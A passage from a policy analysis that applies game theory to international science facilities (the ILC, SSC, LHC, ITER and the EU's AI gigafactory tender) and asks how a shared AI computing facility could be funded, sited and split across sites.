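The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma when declaring lowers a side's payoff by 0.5 and delay does not lower it. Each side then does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and miss the gain of 1 that a joint pledge would have brought each of them.

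When a side loses 1 by delay, it prefers to declare if it expects the other to wait, because it loses only 0.5 by declaring alone. It still prefers to wait if it expects the other to declare. The stable outcomes are now the two in which exactly one side declares first. The same holds whenever a side loses more by delay than by declaring alone.

Even when delay is costly, the two sides may not agree quickly, because each would still rather wait while the other declares. Suppose neither can predict what the other will do. If the delay cost is 1, the only equilibrium is for each to declare with a probability of one in three, which makes declaring and waiting equally attractive. The chance that both wait is then four in nine. If the delay cost is 2.5, each declares with a probability of two in three, and the chance that both wait falls to one in nine.

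Governments lost almost nothing by delaying the ILC, because the Higgs boson will have the same properties in 2050 as it has today. One member of the ministry's 2022 panel suggested that the project's scientific importance might increase when there was no significant progress elsewhere. Delay did hurt the physicists, some of whom had spent their careers on linear colliders, but they could not commit on their governments' behalf.

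*Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) analyses this kind of waiting. Any one member of a group can supply a public good, which then benefits everybody, but only that person knows what it would cost them. Each person waits, hoping somebody else will act. The longer nobody acts, the more each person learns about the others' costs, because anyone with a low cost would have acted already. In the end, the person with the lowest cost supplies the good, and the group's loss is the time it spent waiting.

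No government could have built the ILC alone, but a single government could have made the opening declaration, which would have benefited all the others by letting negotiations begin. Thirteen years without a declaration suggest that making one was a heavy burden for every government, or that none of them valued the collider enough to take on the burden of starting negotiations. In Bliss and Nalebuff's model, someone eventually provides the good because everyone would rather have it sooner, so governments that barely mind the delay can wait almost indefinitely.

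The two-sided model makes a deal look easier than it would have been because it treats the partners as a single player. The United States, Germany and Britain would have had to agree on shares among themselves after Japan declared, and each could have waited for the others. The model also assumes that the collider was worth 5 to each side. If it was worth only 3 to Japan, the total value would have been no more than the cost, and no order of steps would have produced a deal. The Science Council's doubts in 2018 were about the collider's value to Japan, so the waiting game can explain the stall only if the government valued the collider more than the council did.

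### What happened when the United States went first

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) gives some idea of what Japan might have faced if it had declared that it would host the linear collider. The SSC was to be a proton collider in an 87-kilometre ring, with about twenty times the energy of the most powerful machine then running. President Reagan approved it in 1987. States across the country competed to host it, and in November 1988 the Department of Energy chose a site near Waxahachie, Texas. American officials had talked of foreign contributions from the beginning, but they pursued them in earnest only after the site was chosen.

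By 1991 the official budget was about 8.25 billion dollars, and the department hoped to raise about 1.7 billion of it, or a fifth, from other countries. India pledged around 50 million dollars, well under 1% of the cost. The US government hoped mainly for money from Japan. President George H. W. Bush raised the matter in Tokyo in January 1992, but Japan made no commitment. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the United States had spent about 2 billion dollars and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

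The model assumes that the side that waits trims its offer by a quarter, but the countries the United States approached about the SSC offered almost nothing. One reason is that the United States had presented the SSC as an American machine that would restore American leadership in particle physics. Other governments had no say in its site or design, and they could expect their physicists to use it and read its results without paying. Some also had reasons unrelated to the United States having committed first. European countries were planning the LHC at CERN, and Japan's economic boom had just ended.

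It is harder to say whether the lack of partners killed the project. The estimated cost had risen from 4.4 billion dollars in 1987 to more than 10 billion by 1993, partly because of inflation and partly because of design changes. Critics in Congress blamed poor management. The federal government was trying to cut its deficit, the end of the Cold War had weakened the case for projects of national prestige, and the space station was competing for the same money. Some prominent physicists in other fields, including the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson, testified against the SSC. Members of Congress from the states that had lost the site also had less reason to vote for it. In *Tunnel Visions* (2015), the historians Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb describe a failure with many causes. Foreign money would probably have helped in Congress, because its absence let opponents ask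 why American taxpayers should pay for everybody's science. But 1.7 billion dollars of it would not have covered the rise in cost.

The SSC supports the Japanese ministry's fear that a country that chooses its site first will end up with almost no partners, as the United States did. It weakens the fear that the host will then be trapped into finishing the machine. The United States was able to cancel the project, though it lost 2 billion dollars and about 2,000 people lost their jobs.

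CERN went first with the LHC and attracted partners. In December 1994 its member states approved a two-stage version that they could afford themselves, with some of the magnets left for the second stage. They invited other countries to contribute so that CERN could build the full machine at once. Japan pledged money in 1995 and the United States promised $531 million in 1997, by which time CERN had decided on a single stage. CERN had two advantages that the SSC lacked, a permanent budget from its members and an existing tunnel. American physicists also needed somewhere to work after the SSC was cancelled. But other hosts could still copy CERN's offer, which asked outsiders to improve a machine that it was going to build anyway, whereas the United States had asked them to cover a shortfall in the SSC's budget. Germany's early start on the European XFEL looks more like CERN's approach.

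### What physics contributed to the deadlock

The ILC deadlocked partly because governments lost little by waiting for a Higgs measurement. AI has military and commercial value, so governments would lose a lot by delaying a shared AI facility. Under the model, one side should therefore be readier to commit first.

Committing first could be less risky for the host of a shared AI facility than it was for Japan. The ILC's preparatory laboratory would have been of little use to Japan unless the collider was later built, whereas a host could use the first stage of an AI facility even if no partner joined, as with CERN's two-stage plan for the LHC. But partners might also offer less, since they would know the host would go ahead without them.

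MEXT also treated the ILC as basic research and sent it to the Science Council for review. A government that skipped such a review for an AI facility would still have to settle whether and how much its partners would pay.

Other parts of the deadlock would arise with any shared facility built on a single site. The host pays much more than the other members, so no government can say what it will contribute until it knows which country will host. A government that volunteers to host loses bargaining power, and finance ministries dislike approving money for a facility whose site is undecided. The other governments can also each wait for another to commit first. An AI facility would face the same problems unless its sponsors found a way for governments to make their pledges conditional on the choice of site.

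The large losses from delay in AI would also fall unevenly, a complication the collider did not have. States without frontier developers would lose the most by waiting, so they would face the most pressure to declare first and accept worse terms. The United States, with its own developers and chip designers, could hold out longer than any partner, even though it would be the strongest candidate for host. A government that cannot wait may also decide that building a smaller centre at home is better than either declaring alone or waiting for others. In the model, a national centre with a net gain of just 0.25 would be better than declaring alone, which loses 0.5, and the shared facility would stall even though every government wanted to move quickly.

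## Pledges made before a site is chosen: the EU's AI gigafactories

The collider's deadlock lasted because a government that committed first risked having to pay most of the bill. A conditional pledge, which is a binding promise to pay only if a stated condition is met, should remove that risk. The condition might be that other governments cover the rest of the cost, or that the facility is built on the pledging government's own territory. The European Union has based a scheme for large AI computing centres on the second kind of pledge, and eighteen member states had signed up to it by July 2026.

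### Why a conditional pledge should break a deadlock

In the earlier model of the waiting game, the collider cost 8 and was worth 5 to each side. Waiting was attractive because a side that let the other declare first could cut its own contribution from 4 to 3. Suppose instead that each side can pledge 4 on condition that the other also pledges 4. If only one side pledges, its pledge lapses and nobody builds the collider.

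| Outcome (Japan's gain, partners' gain) | Ordinary declaration | Conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Both pledge | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only Japan pledges | −0.5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only the partners pledge | 2, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Both wait | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Pledging now leaves a side at least as well off as waiting, whatever the other side does. The condition protects the side that pledges first, which no longer loses 0.5 if it pledges alone. More importantly, it removes the reward for waiting. If the condition protected only the first side, the other would still gain 2 by waiting but only 1 by pledging.

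Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed a more general version in which each person decides how much to offer. If the offers cover the cost, the group gets the good, and if they fall short, everyone gets their money back. In the collider example, the cost is 8 and neither side would offer more than 5, so each knows the collider can be built only if it offers at least 3. That offer is refunded if the collider isn't built. Any pair of offers between 3 and 5 that adds up to 8 is stable, because a side that offered less would lose the collider and a side that offered more would waste money.

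Two offers of nothing are also stable in a weak sense, because either side would have to pay 8 to rescue the project alone, and it is worth only 5 to them. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that a stricter test of stability rules out such failures. The test discards pointless offers and keeps only outcomes that remain stable when other players make small mistakes. In those outcomes, the group gets the good and nobody pays more than it is worth to them.

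The theorem assumes that each player knows what the good is worth to the others, but governments negotiating over a collider or a computing centre do not know this. A side that has to guess may offer a little less than it could afford, and the total may then miss the threshold. The refund rule also does not settle who pays 3 and who pays 5. The condition must also be credible, because partners who expect Japan to make a better offer after a failed round will wait for that offer.

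A threshold alone would not have solved the collider's problem, because what each government should pay depends on who hosts. A government could deal with this by pledging two amounts, a large one if it hosts and a smaller one if it does not. Germany and Britain could then have said how much they would pay towards a Japanese collider without waiting for Japan to declare itself the host, but neither did.

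### The rules of the EU scheme

The EU uses the name "AI gigafactory" for a computing centre that can train and run very large AI models. A full-sized one must have the computing power of at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about three times that of JUPITER, the German supercomputer that is the most powerful of the EU's existing AI centres. The buyer is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a body in Luxembourg through which the EU and 38 countries buy supercomputers together. The rules come from the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) and from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). They work as follows:

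1. Before the tender opens, a member state promises to fund its share of any gigafactory that EuroHPC JU selects on its territory. The promise binds the state wherever in the country the site is, though the state may set a ceiling on the amount.
2. Companies and investors form a consortium, choose one or more sites in the EU and submit a bid.
3. Independent technical and financial experts assess the bids. EuroHPC JU ranks them, and its governing board awards contracts from the top of the list until the money runs out.
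4. If the board selects a site in the state's territory, the state has to pay. If it selects none, the promise lapses, and the state may still choose to buy computing time from a gigafactory elsewhere.
5. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host state at least matches it. The consortium pays for the rest of the equipment, the building and the running costs.

The equipment that counts towards the 17% includes chips, storage, networks, racks, their cooling and the initial software. If a host pays more than the EU in return for extra computing time, it has to follow the EU's state aid rules, which restrict subsidies to companies.

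The regulation allows two forms of support. In one, EuroHPC JU pays part of the equipment cost upfront and owns a corresponding share of the equipment for at least five years. The other is offtake, a commitment to buy a set amount of computing time over a set period. Before the tender, EuroHPC JU wrote that it expected to let each consortium choose, but the tender it published in July 2026 provides only for offtake. Payments start once the site has passed a technical audit and begun operating, which must happen within 18 months of signature, and continue for five years.

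Offtake also protects the host government because the consortium has to raise the whole cost of construction itself and bear any overrun, so the host does not pay for a site that never opens. But the state is then only a large customer of the gigafactory and owns none of it.

EuroHPC JU told member states that they would have no role in evaluating or selecting bids. A subsidy counts as state aid only if the decision to grant it can be attributed to a government, so the EU wanted to keep governments out of the decision. It also warned them against limiting their pledges to projects in a single country, since that would give them some control over which consortia they financed.

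The separation is incomplete, however. The governing board that makes the final selection consists of the European Commission, the 38 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). A bid needs a firm funding commitment from its host state to win, so a government that pledges nothing rules out every site on its territory. A government can also join a bid. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) lists the Spanish government and the regional government of Catalonia as members of Spain's consortium, alongside Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

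### One gigafactory in numbers

Suppose a consortium plans a gigafactory with 4 billion euros of eligible equipment. The EU would buy computing time worth 17% of that, or 680 million euros, and the host state would buy at least another 680 million. The consortium would have to cover the rest, up to 2.64 billion euros, plus the building and running costs, from other customers and investors.

If computing equipment makes up the usual two-thirds of the cost, the whole facility might cost 6 billion euros. The host would then pay about 11%, whereas Japan would have paid half the cost of the International Linear Collider. The host of a gigafactory would still pay half of the public contribution, however. The EU scheme makes the host's bill affordable mainly by bringing in private money.

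In the tender, EuroHPC JU divided the gigafactories into medium and large sites, each with its own ceiling on EU funding. The example fits only one of these categories.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum chips in phase one (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money in phase one, per project | 100 million euros | 200 million euros |
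| Minimum chips in phase two (H100 equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money in phase two, per project | Up to 400 million euros | Up to 800 million euros |
| Most the EU would pay in total | 2 billion euros | 3 billion euros |

A medium project can get at most 500 million euros from the EU, so one with 4 billion euros of equipment would get 12.5% of that cost instead of 17%. A large project with the same equipment could get the full 17%, or 680 million euros, but only 200 million would be firm. The other 480 million depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which was still under negotiation when the tender opened.

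If the EU spent its maximum of 5 billion euros on the whole scheme and the host states matched it, public funding would reach the advertised 10 billion. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, reports that the Commission expects this to attract another 20 billion from private investors. But the EU has firmly committed only 1 billion, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* on the day the tender opened. With matching by the host states, firm public funding comes to 2 billion euros, or about 290 million for each of seven sites.

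### A late opening and a moving deadline

Member governments wanted the pledges made before a site was chosen. In negotiations in late 2025, they added a joint procurement agreement to the Commission's proposal as the basis for launching the call, according to the Council of the EU, where their ministers meet. The regulation requires each host state to make its commitment before the call opens, and EuroHPC JU planned to open it in February 2026 or later.

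According to a paper from the Council of the EU, states would have less time to raise their contributions, particularly from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, if the regulation came into force late. The ministers therefore had it take effect on 20 January 2026, the day after publication, instead of twenty days after. The call still did not open until 30 July.

By then EuroHPC JU had loosened the rule on pledges. Its note had allowed provisional commitments only from states that had not yet passed their 2026 budgets, with firm ones due six weeks before the tender closed. Its June slides extended this to all states, making commitments "indicative" at the launch and binding six weeks before closing. The tender documents, dated two days before the launch, still had an empty annex for each state's commitment.

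The eighteen states that had signed the procurement agreement by the launch included Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, but not the Netherlands, Belgium or Austria. The deadline for bids then moved several times:

- 12 November 2026 was the original date for all bids.
- In October EuroHPC JU moved it to 3 December.
- On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the date for medium sites to 4 February 2027 and kept 3 December for large ones.
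- In late November the date for large sites moved to 30 December, according to El Derecho and El Plural's *Bruselas retrasa hasta el 30 de diciembre las candidaturas para sus gigafactorías* (2026).

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the later deadline for medium sites to all member states needing time to complete their "national budgetary procedures" and submit their commitments. El Derecho, citing unnamed sources, reports that the deadline for large sites was extended to give bidders more time to prepare their proposals. The Commission still expected to award contracts in early 2027. Neither deadline had passed by early December 2026, so it was too early to know how many consortia would bid.

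Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributed the October postponement to a lack of bids. The missing bids are weak evidence of low interest, because the deadline was still three weeks away. Companies in a sealed tender have little reason to submit early, since they can use the remaining time to improve their prices. The postponement itself is stronger evidence, because organisers rarely extend a deadline when everybody is ready.

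Bidders also faced changing terms. In November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had begun to demand more powerful chips, which pushed consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive products. Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita*, blamed bureaucracy for delaying the Czech project.

### Pledges still have to pass through national budgets

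A conditional pledge protects a government if others don't commit, but the government still has to find the money. The EU's timetable made this harder than necessary. Firm pledges were due six weeks before the 12 November deadline, around 1 October. Euro-area governments have to publish their draft budgets for the following year by 15 October and adopt them by the end of December, so many would have had to promise money that their parliaments had not yet approved. If the six-week rule still applies, pledges for the medium sites are now due around 24 December, when most parliaments will have finished voting on their budgets.

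This explanation makes the delay look fairly harmless, because a budget calendar has an end date, unlike Japan's wait for a clear view of foreign contributions. Medium sites need a pledge of 100 million euros in the first phase and large sites need 200 million, yet EuroHPC JU extended only the medium-site deadline for budgetary reasons. This suggests that the size of the pledge was not the main difficulty, although the states backing large sites may be richer or better prepared.

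In October, Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported that Spain and Portugal had committed 200 million euros for the first phase, the full amount required for a large site. For the second phase, Spain had secured 50 million, while matching the EU's maximum contribution would require up to 800 million. Spain had little reason to reserve more before the EU knew its own budget. The sites reach their full size only in the second phase, though, so on these figures the pledges cover the start of a gigafactory but little of its expansion.

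A pledge also has to outlast the government that makes it. A binding commitment should do so, and Spain may be the first test. The conservative People's Party won the country's general election on 29 November, a month before bids for the large sites were due.

Some of the pledges were less conditional than they looked. A state that wanted to use its allocation from the recovery fund had to transfer the money irrevocably to EuroHPC JU by 31 August 2026, well before any site was selected. If its site lost, EuroHPC JU would keep the money and spend it in that state, either on the losing site or on another AI or quantum project the state had named. The state could not get the money back for other purposes, as it could under Bagnoli and Lipman's refund rule.

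Conditional pledges also tie up money. If all eighteen signatories had pledged just the 100 million euros that a medium site needs in its first phase, they would have set aside 1.8 billion, but seven winning sites need only 1 billion in matching money. Ministries cannot spend the excess on anything else until the sites are selected.

So far, several governments have agreed in advance to host a gigafactory and pay a fixed share of it, which never happened with the ILC. The sums are much smaller than the ILC's, and the governments' decisions have slipped by months instead of years. Firmer evidence of progress will come from the number of states with binding pledges on 4 February and the number of contracts that EuroHPC JU signs in 2027.

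### Whether seven sites can stand in for one shared facility

The gigafactories resemble a shared AI facility in that every member state helps to pay for sites in other countries, because all 27 contribute to the EU budget. The Netherlands, which did not sign the procurement agreement, will still pay a little towards a gigafactory in Germany or Italy.

This works because the EU already had a common budget and a law fixing how much of it a gigafactory could get. A host state therefore knew the limits of its partners' contribution before making its own pledge, whereas Japan never found out what the United States and Europe would offer. Countries on different continents, such as the United States, Japan, Britain and Canada, would have no such budget for a shared AI facility. They would have to rely on pledges that take effect only when the total reaches the cost, as in Bagnoli and Lipman's model,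 and the EU scheme does not test such pledges.

The option for states to share the host's contribution comes closest to such a test. EuroHPC JU gives the example of one state paying 120 million euros and another 80 million towards the same large site. Spain and Portugal had the money for the first phase, but by late October they had not agreed on a joint project, according to Economía Digital. In a project with sites in several countries, each state has to pay only for the site on its own territory, so the scheme rarely requires a state to send money directly across a border.

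The gigafactories also differ from the collider in that industry pays most of the cost. This keeps the host's contribution small, but it also lets companies delay the project. A state's pledge does not reassure an investor who doubts that customers will rent the chips. Bidders on the large sites may have been given extra time because of such doubts, or only because a bid of several billion euros takes a long time to prepare. A facility without commercial customers, such as a "CERN for AI", could not rely on private investors for two-thirds of its equipment.

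The gigafactories are also smaller than the largest private training sites. At full size, the seven together would have at least the computing power of 600,000 H100 chips, with room for about 930 megawatts of computing equipment. That capacity would make a substantial frontier training site if it were in one place, but not if it is spread over seven with no guarantee that a single job could use all of them. A large gigafactory needs to provide for only 150 megawatts, although a consortium may build a bigger one at its own expense.

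Governments would be buying only a share of a site's computing time, which the operator would schedule alongside the work of commercial customers. If they needed an undivided block of chips for a very large training run, the operator would only have to provide it on a "best-efforts basis". A government that wanted to train a frontier model on a fixed date would need a stronger promise.

The EU scheme also makes pledging easier because it has several winners. If the seven sites went to seven of the eighteen signatories, each would have on average a 39% chance of hosting one. In a contest for a single shared facility, most candidates would lose, and each would have to reserve a far larger sum until the decision. If three candidates competed for the 10-billion-euro facility from the earlier illustration, with a host share of one third, they would together have to set aside about 10 billion euros,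 but only the winner would spend its 3.3 billion. Their finance ministries would probably agree to that only if the selection had a firm date.

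## How a site is chosen, and what its host controls

Only one country can host a linear collider, whereas the EU's gigafactory tender can have seven winners. Governments can share a collider's costs, component orders and staff posts, but they cannot divide the tunnel. The choice of site is therefore a contest with a single winner, and a government that expects to lose has a reason to withhold money. Such a contest could have stalled the ILC only if several countries had wanted to host it.

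### How far the collider was a contest

The collider's designers had to estimate the cost of its tunnels before a site was chosen. Barish's team asked for a "sample site" in each of Asia, Europe and the Americas and designed the same 31-kilometre machine for all three (*Siting the ILC*, 2007). One site was near CERN, one was in the Japanese mountains, and one was under Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory near Chicago. *A potential US site for the ILC* (ILC Newsline, 2012) reports that the design fitted all three at similar cost. Offering a sample site carried no commitment. Fred Asiri, who led the siting work at SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, said in *Tailoring the ILC* (2007) that the Fermilab site "won't necessarily be the final location".

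CERN's interest in hosting the collider was partly defensive. In 2006, some European physicists discussing their strategy worried about what would become of CERN if the collider went to Illinois, to Asia or to another part of Europe. *Towards the European strategy for particle physics* records the reply that CERN was also a candidate, and that a 50-kilometre machine would fit between Lake Geneva and the Jura mountains. But CERN never made a bid. By 2013, Europe's official strategy called the Japanese physicists' offer to host the collider "most welcome", according to the *Report of the International Committee for Future Accelerators* (2019).

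In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that the United States announce its "strong intent" to become the host and that Fermilab make winning the collider its top priority. The committee also proposed spending 300 to 500 million dollars on accelerator research before any decision to build, according to the National Academies' *Findings and Recommended Actions*. The Department of Energy was more guarded, expressing interest in hosting the machine at Fermilab "subject to cost and scientific validation", according to Fermilab's *Group will provide guidance and advice on proposed International Linear Collider accelerator*.

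Fermilab settled on a rough north-south line for the tunnel and recruited local residents to advise on it. One of them was a founding member of Citizens Against the Collider Here, a group formed to oppose Illinois's bid for the Superconducting Super Collider in the 1980s. The panel, the Fermilab ILC Citizens' Task Force (2008), had 26 members and met monthly for over a year. It concluded that the ILC's high cost made an early start in Illinois unlikely.

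American officials began to doubt the timetable before the residents did. In February 2007 Raymond Orbach, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, asked physicists what they should invest in if the collider did not run until the middle or end of the 2020s. *Fermilab's path to the future* (Clements) describes the laboratory's answer, Project X, a proton accelerator that would cost about 500 million dollars and fill the gap. Fermilab's stated goal was still to host the ILC.

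On 11 December 2007 Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council, which had a deficit of 80 million pounds, announced that it would stop investing in the collider. It saw no "practicable path" to building the machine on a reasonable timescale, ILC Newsline (2007) reported. A week later the US budget provided 15 million dollars for ILC research instead of the 60 million requested. CERN Courier's *UK and US announce budget bombshells for particle physics* (2008) notes that the laboratories might already have spent the 15 million, because the financial year had started in October. SLAC stopped its ILC work on 1 January.

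In May 2008 a panel that advises the US government on particle physics recommended about 35 million dollars a year for ILC research, enough to keep American physicists involved wherever the collider was built. It left the choice of site to international negotiations. Barish (2008), in *The P5 Report and its implications for the ILC*, was disappointed that the panel did little to encourage hopes of a US site. In 2012 a physicist suggested a cheap, shallow tunnel at Hanford, a government site in Washington state, but Barish noted that nobody was actively considering an American site. Fermilab's bid had a tunnel alignment and a residents' panel, but the US government had never made an offer to host the collider.

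Japan's physicists chose a site in the Kitakami mountains of Tōhoku in 2013. Five years later the choice was still unofficial because the government had not formally backed the project, according to Physics Today's *Japan tests the waters for hosting International Linear Collider* (2018).

*The Linear Collider Facility (LCF) at CERN* (2025) proposed a machine similar to the ILC, in a longer, 33.5-kilometre tunnel, as CERN's own next project. Its first stage would cost about 8.3 billion Swiss francs and could start taking data by 2042. The proposal was not a rival bid to the ILC. Many of the same physicists worked on both, and the ILC International Development Team and ILC-Japan told Europe's planners that their own paper was "not a proposal for a CERN future project". The physicists had two possible sites for a linear collider, but no government was competing for either.

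### The contest over ITER

Several sites competed to host ITER, the fusion reactor now under construction in southern France, whereas the ILC had no such contest. The project began with talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and engineers finished the design in 2001. ITER's *28 June 2005* (2015) lists four proposed sites. A Canadian consortium offered Clarington, Ontario, in 2001. Spain offered Vandellòs and Japan offered Rokkasho in 2002, and the EU formally proposed Cadarache, in France, in 2003.

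The EU resolved its internal rivalry first. In November 2003 its research ministers voted unanimously for Cadarache, and Spain received the agency that would manage Europe's contributions to the reactor. The Canadian consortium withdrew the following month, leaving Cadarache and Rokkasho as the remaining candidates.

Ministers from the six ITER members met in Reston, Virginia, just before Christmas 2003, hoping to choose a site. China and Russia backed the EU's site at Cadarache, France, while the United States and South Korea backed Japan's. The ministers declared that they had "two excellent sites" and asked for more studies. Critics of Cadarache pointed out that it was about 100 kilometres from the port where the largest components would arrive, and that the area had earthquakes. Politics also mattered. The United States had invaded Iraq that spring against French opposition, and ITER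 (2025) mentions the tensions of the time in its account of the negotiations. Each side also tried to win over one of the other's supporters. A four-to-two majority would have formally settled the matter, but it could have driven out members whose money the project needed.

Japan and the EU each offered the other compensation for giving up its site. Japan offered European companies about 57 billion yen of orders and half the cost of new research facilities in Europe. The EU then made Japan a similar offer. According to NS Energy's *Contracts clause drags out settlement for site location*, Japan rejected it because a joint venture would have placed the orders, leaving Japan little authority to direct them to Japanese firms.

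In November 2004 the EU's ministers approved building ITER at Cadarache with whichever members chose to join, according to Physics Today's *Barring ITER Site Consensus, Europe Will Forge Ahead* (2005). ITER calls this plan "part threat, part actual prospect". In April 2005 the Japanese and European ministers set themselves a deadline of the G8 summit in July. In May France announced that an agreement was close, but a Japanese official denied that his government had ever suggested it would concede, according to CORDIS's *France and Japan disagree over outcome of ITER meeting*. On 28 June 2005, in Moscow, all six members agreed on Cadarache.

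### What Japan received for losing

The settlement worked through side payments, benefits that the winner of a contest gives the loser outside the main agreement. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) and Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) describe the terms:

- Japan would pay 10% of the construction cost, but its companies would get about 20% of the industrial work. The extra 10% would come out of the EU's share.
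- Japan could supply about 20% of the scientific staff.
- The EU would support a Japanese candidate for director general.
- The EU and Japan would each put 46 billion yen, or 339 million euros, into fusion research projects in Japan, known as the Broader Approach.
- The EU would back a Japanese bid to host DEMO, the planned successor to ITER.

The main payments can be compared as shares of ITER's construction cost. Times Higher Education's *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France* puts the EU's contribution to the Broader Approach at up to 8% of that cost. The table uses that figure for both the EU and Japan, since they paid equal amounts.

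| Percentage of ITER's construction cost | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Payment towards the reactor | 50 | 10 |
| Payment towards projects in Japan | 8 | 8 |
| Total payments | 58 | 18 |
| Reactor work for its own industry | 40 | 20 |
| Research projects on its territory | 0 | 16 |
| Total work and projects | 40 | 36 |

Japan did well despite losing the reactor. It paid 18 and received work and projects worth 36, while the EU paid 58 and received 40 along with the reactor. These figures somewhat overstate Japan's advantage, because part of the European money for projects in Japan could go to equipment made in Europe. They also leave out what Cadarache gained from having the reactor and its staff nearby.

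When India joined ITER in December 2005, the members agreed to divide the construction cost into elevenths. The EU took five, or about 45%, and the other six members took one each. They agreed to split the running costs differently, with the EU paying 34%, Japan and the United States 13% each, and the other four members 10% each. The European Commission capped the EU budget's contribution at 40% of the original construction cost, which left the rest of Europe's share mainly to France.

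Side payments worked here under favourable conditions. Two governments wanted the reactor enough to pay for it, and they could transfer many contracts, posts and research projects between them. The EU also had a plausible plan for building without Japan. Yasuo Shimomura, who led the international team, told Physics Today that Japan conceded because it wanted ITER to go ahead and further delay would harm the project. Even so, choosing between the last two candidates took eighteen months. A similar delay in choosing between two sites for an AI facility could last longer than a full generation of chips.

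The ILC had no losing bidder to compensate, so any side payment would have had to go to the host, from partners who wanted the collider but did not want to build it at home. Japan's science ministry knew how much a country could obtain by not hosting, because its own minister, Noriaki Nakayama, had announced the ITER settlement. There is no evidence that this knowledge influenced the ministry's later caution over the collider.

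### Splitting a training run between sites

Companies have preferred to keep the chips for a training run close together. If a run could be split between distant sites, several members could each host part of a shared AI facility, and they would have much less to fight over.

The simplest method is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of a large batch of text. The sites then pool the corrections they have computed and adjust every copy in the same way before starting the next batch. Google has used the method to train its Gemini 2.5 model across neighbouring buildings. In May 2025 the chip designer Nvidia tested a similar approach across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, using a model with 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

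In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI worked out what a much larger version would take. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* imagines a run that draws 10 gigawatts from 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains for 100 days. In that time it needs about 1.8 million updates, so each batch has to take about 4.8 seconds.
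2. To slow training by no more than 5%, the sites must finish pooling their corrections in about a quarter of a second.
3. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Sending the corrections over a connection of 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) per second takes about another 190 milliseconds, so the total just fits.
4. The fibre and switches would cost about 410 million dollars, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres and an even smaller fraction once the chips are included.

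In the worst case, splitting the run makes a 100-day run five days longer. That is a small delay to accept for ending a contest over the site, but Epoch AI assumed new fibre laid over land in one country. Linking sites across an ocean is harder. MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what the plan requires. Even with the whole cable, one set of corrections for the 72-trillion-parameter model would take almost six seconds to send, longer than computing the batch. For a model of 2 trillion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, it would take about 0.16 seconds. Members on one continent could therefore split a very large run with the ordinary method, while members on opposite sides of the Atlantic would need more cables, a smaller model or a way to communicate less.

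Google researchers have developed a method of the last kind, called DiLoCo. Each site trains its copy of the model alone for many steps, often hundreds, then sends a coordinator only the changes to that copy. The coordinator combines the changes from all the sites and sends back an updated model. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) found that researchers had demonstrated the approach on models of up to 10 billion parameters, but had done little to test how well the models performed on practical tasks after further training.

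Google DeepMind addressed that gap in April 2026 with *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which describes a method that removes the need for sites to wait for each other and reports performance comparable to ordinary training, including on later tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over ordinary connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The sites needed 236 times less bandwidth than constant synchronisation would have required. But the model was less than a hundredth the size of Behemoth, so the test is encouraging evidence for intercontinental training but not yet proof that it works at the frontier.

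Companies still have reasons to prefer one campus. Long links break, engineers have to schedule work across sites, and each location needs its own permits. A future training method might also require more communication than distant sites can manage. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link several of them for runs above 10 gigawatts. Microsoft and Google were already building linked gigawatt-scale data centres by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). For a group of governments, the main appeal of linked sites may be that several countries could each host one.

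Splitting the run also changes what each host could do to the others. In both methods every site holds a complete copy of the model, so each additional host government could keep one. But cutting off a site does less damage, because in Google DeepMind's design the coordinator continues once a minimum number of sites have reported. In the researchers' simulation of 2.4 million chips with regular breakdowns, a system divided into 16 groups did useful work 86% of the time, against 40% for a single group. They designed it for faulty hardware, but it should work equally well when a government shuts down its site. If a run on four equal sites needed only three to continue, no host could stop it alone unless it also controlled the coordinator.

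### Where the main proposals would put the machines

*CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends a single "talent hub", where the researchers would work, and between one and five separate compute hubs. With five, up to six countries could each host a hub. Data centres employ few permanent staff, so a country might gain more from hosting the researchers. The talent hub could therefore be a large compensation for a country that did not get a compute hub.

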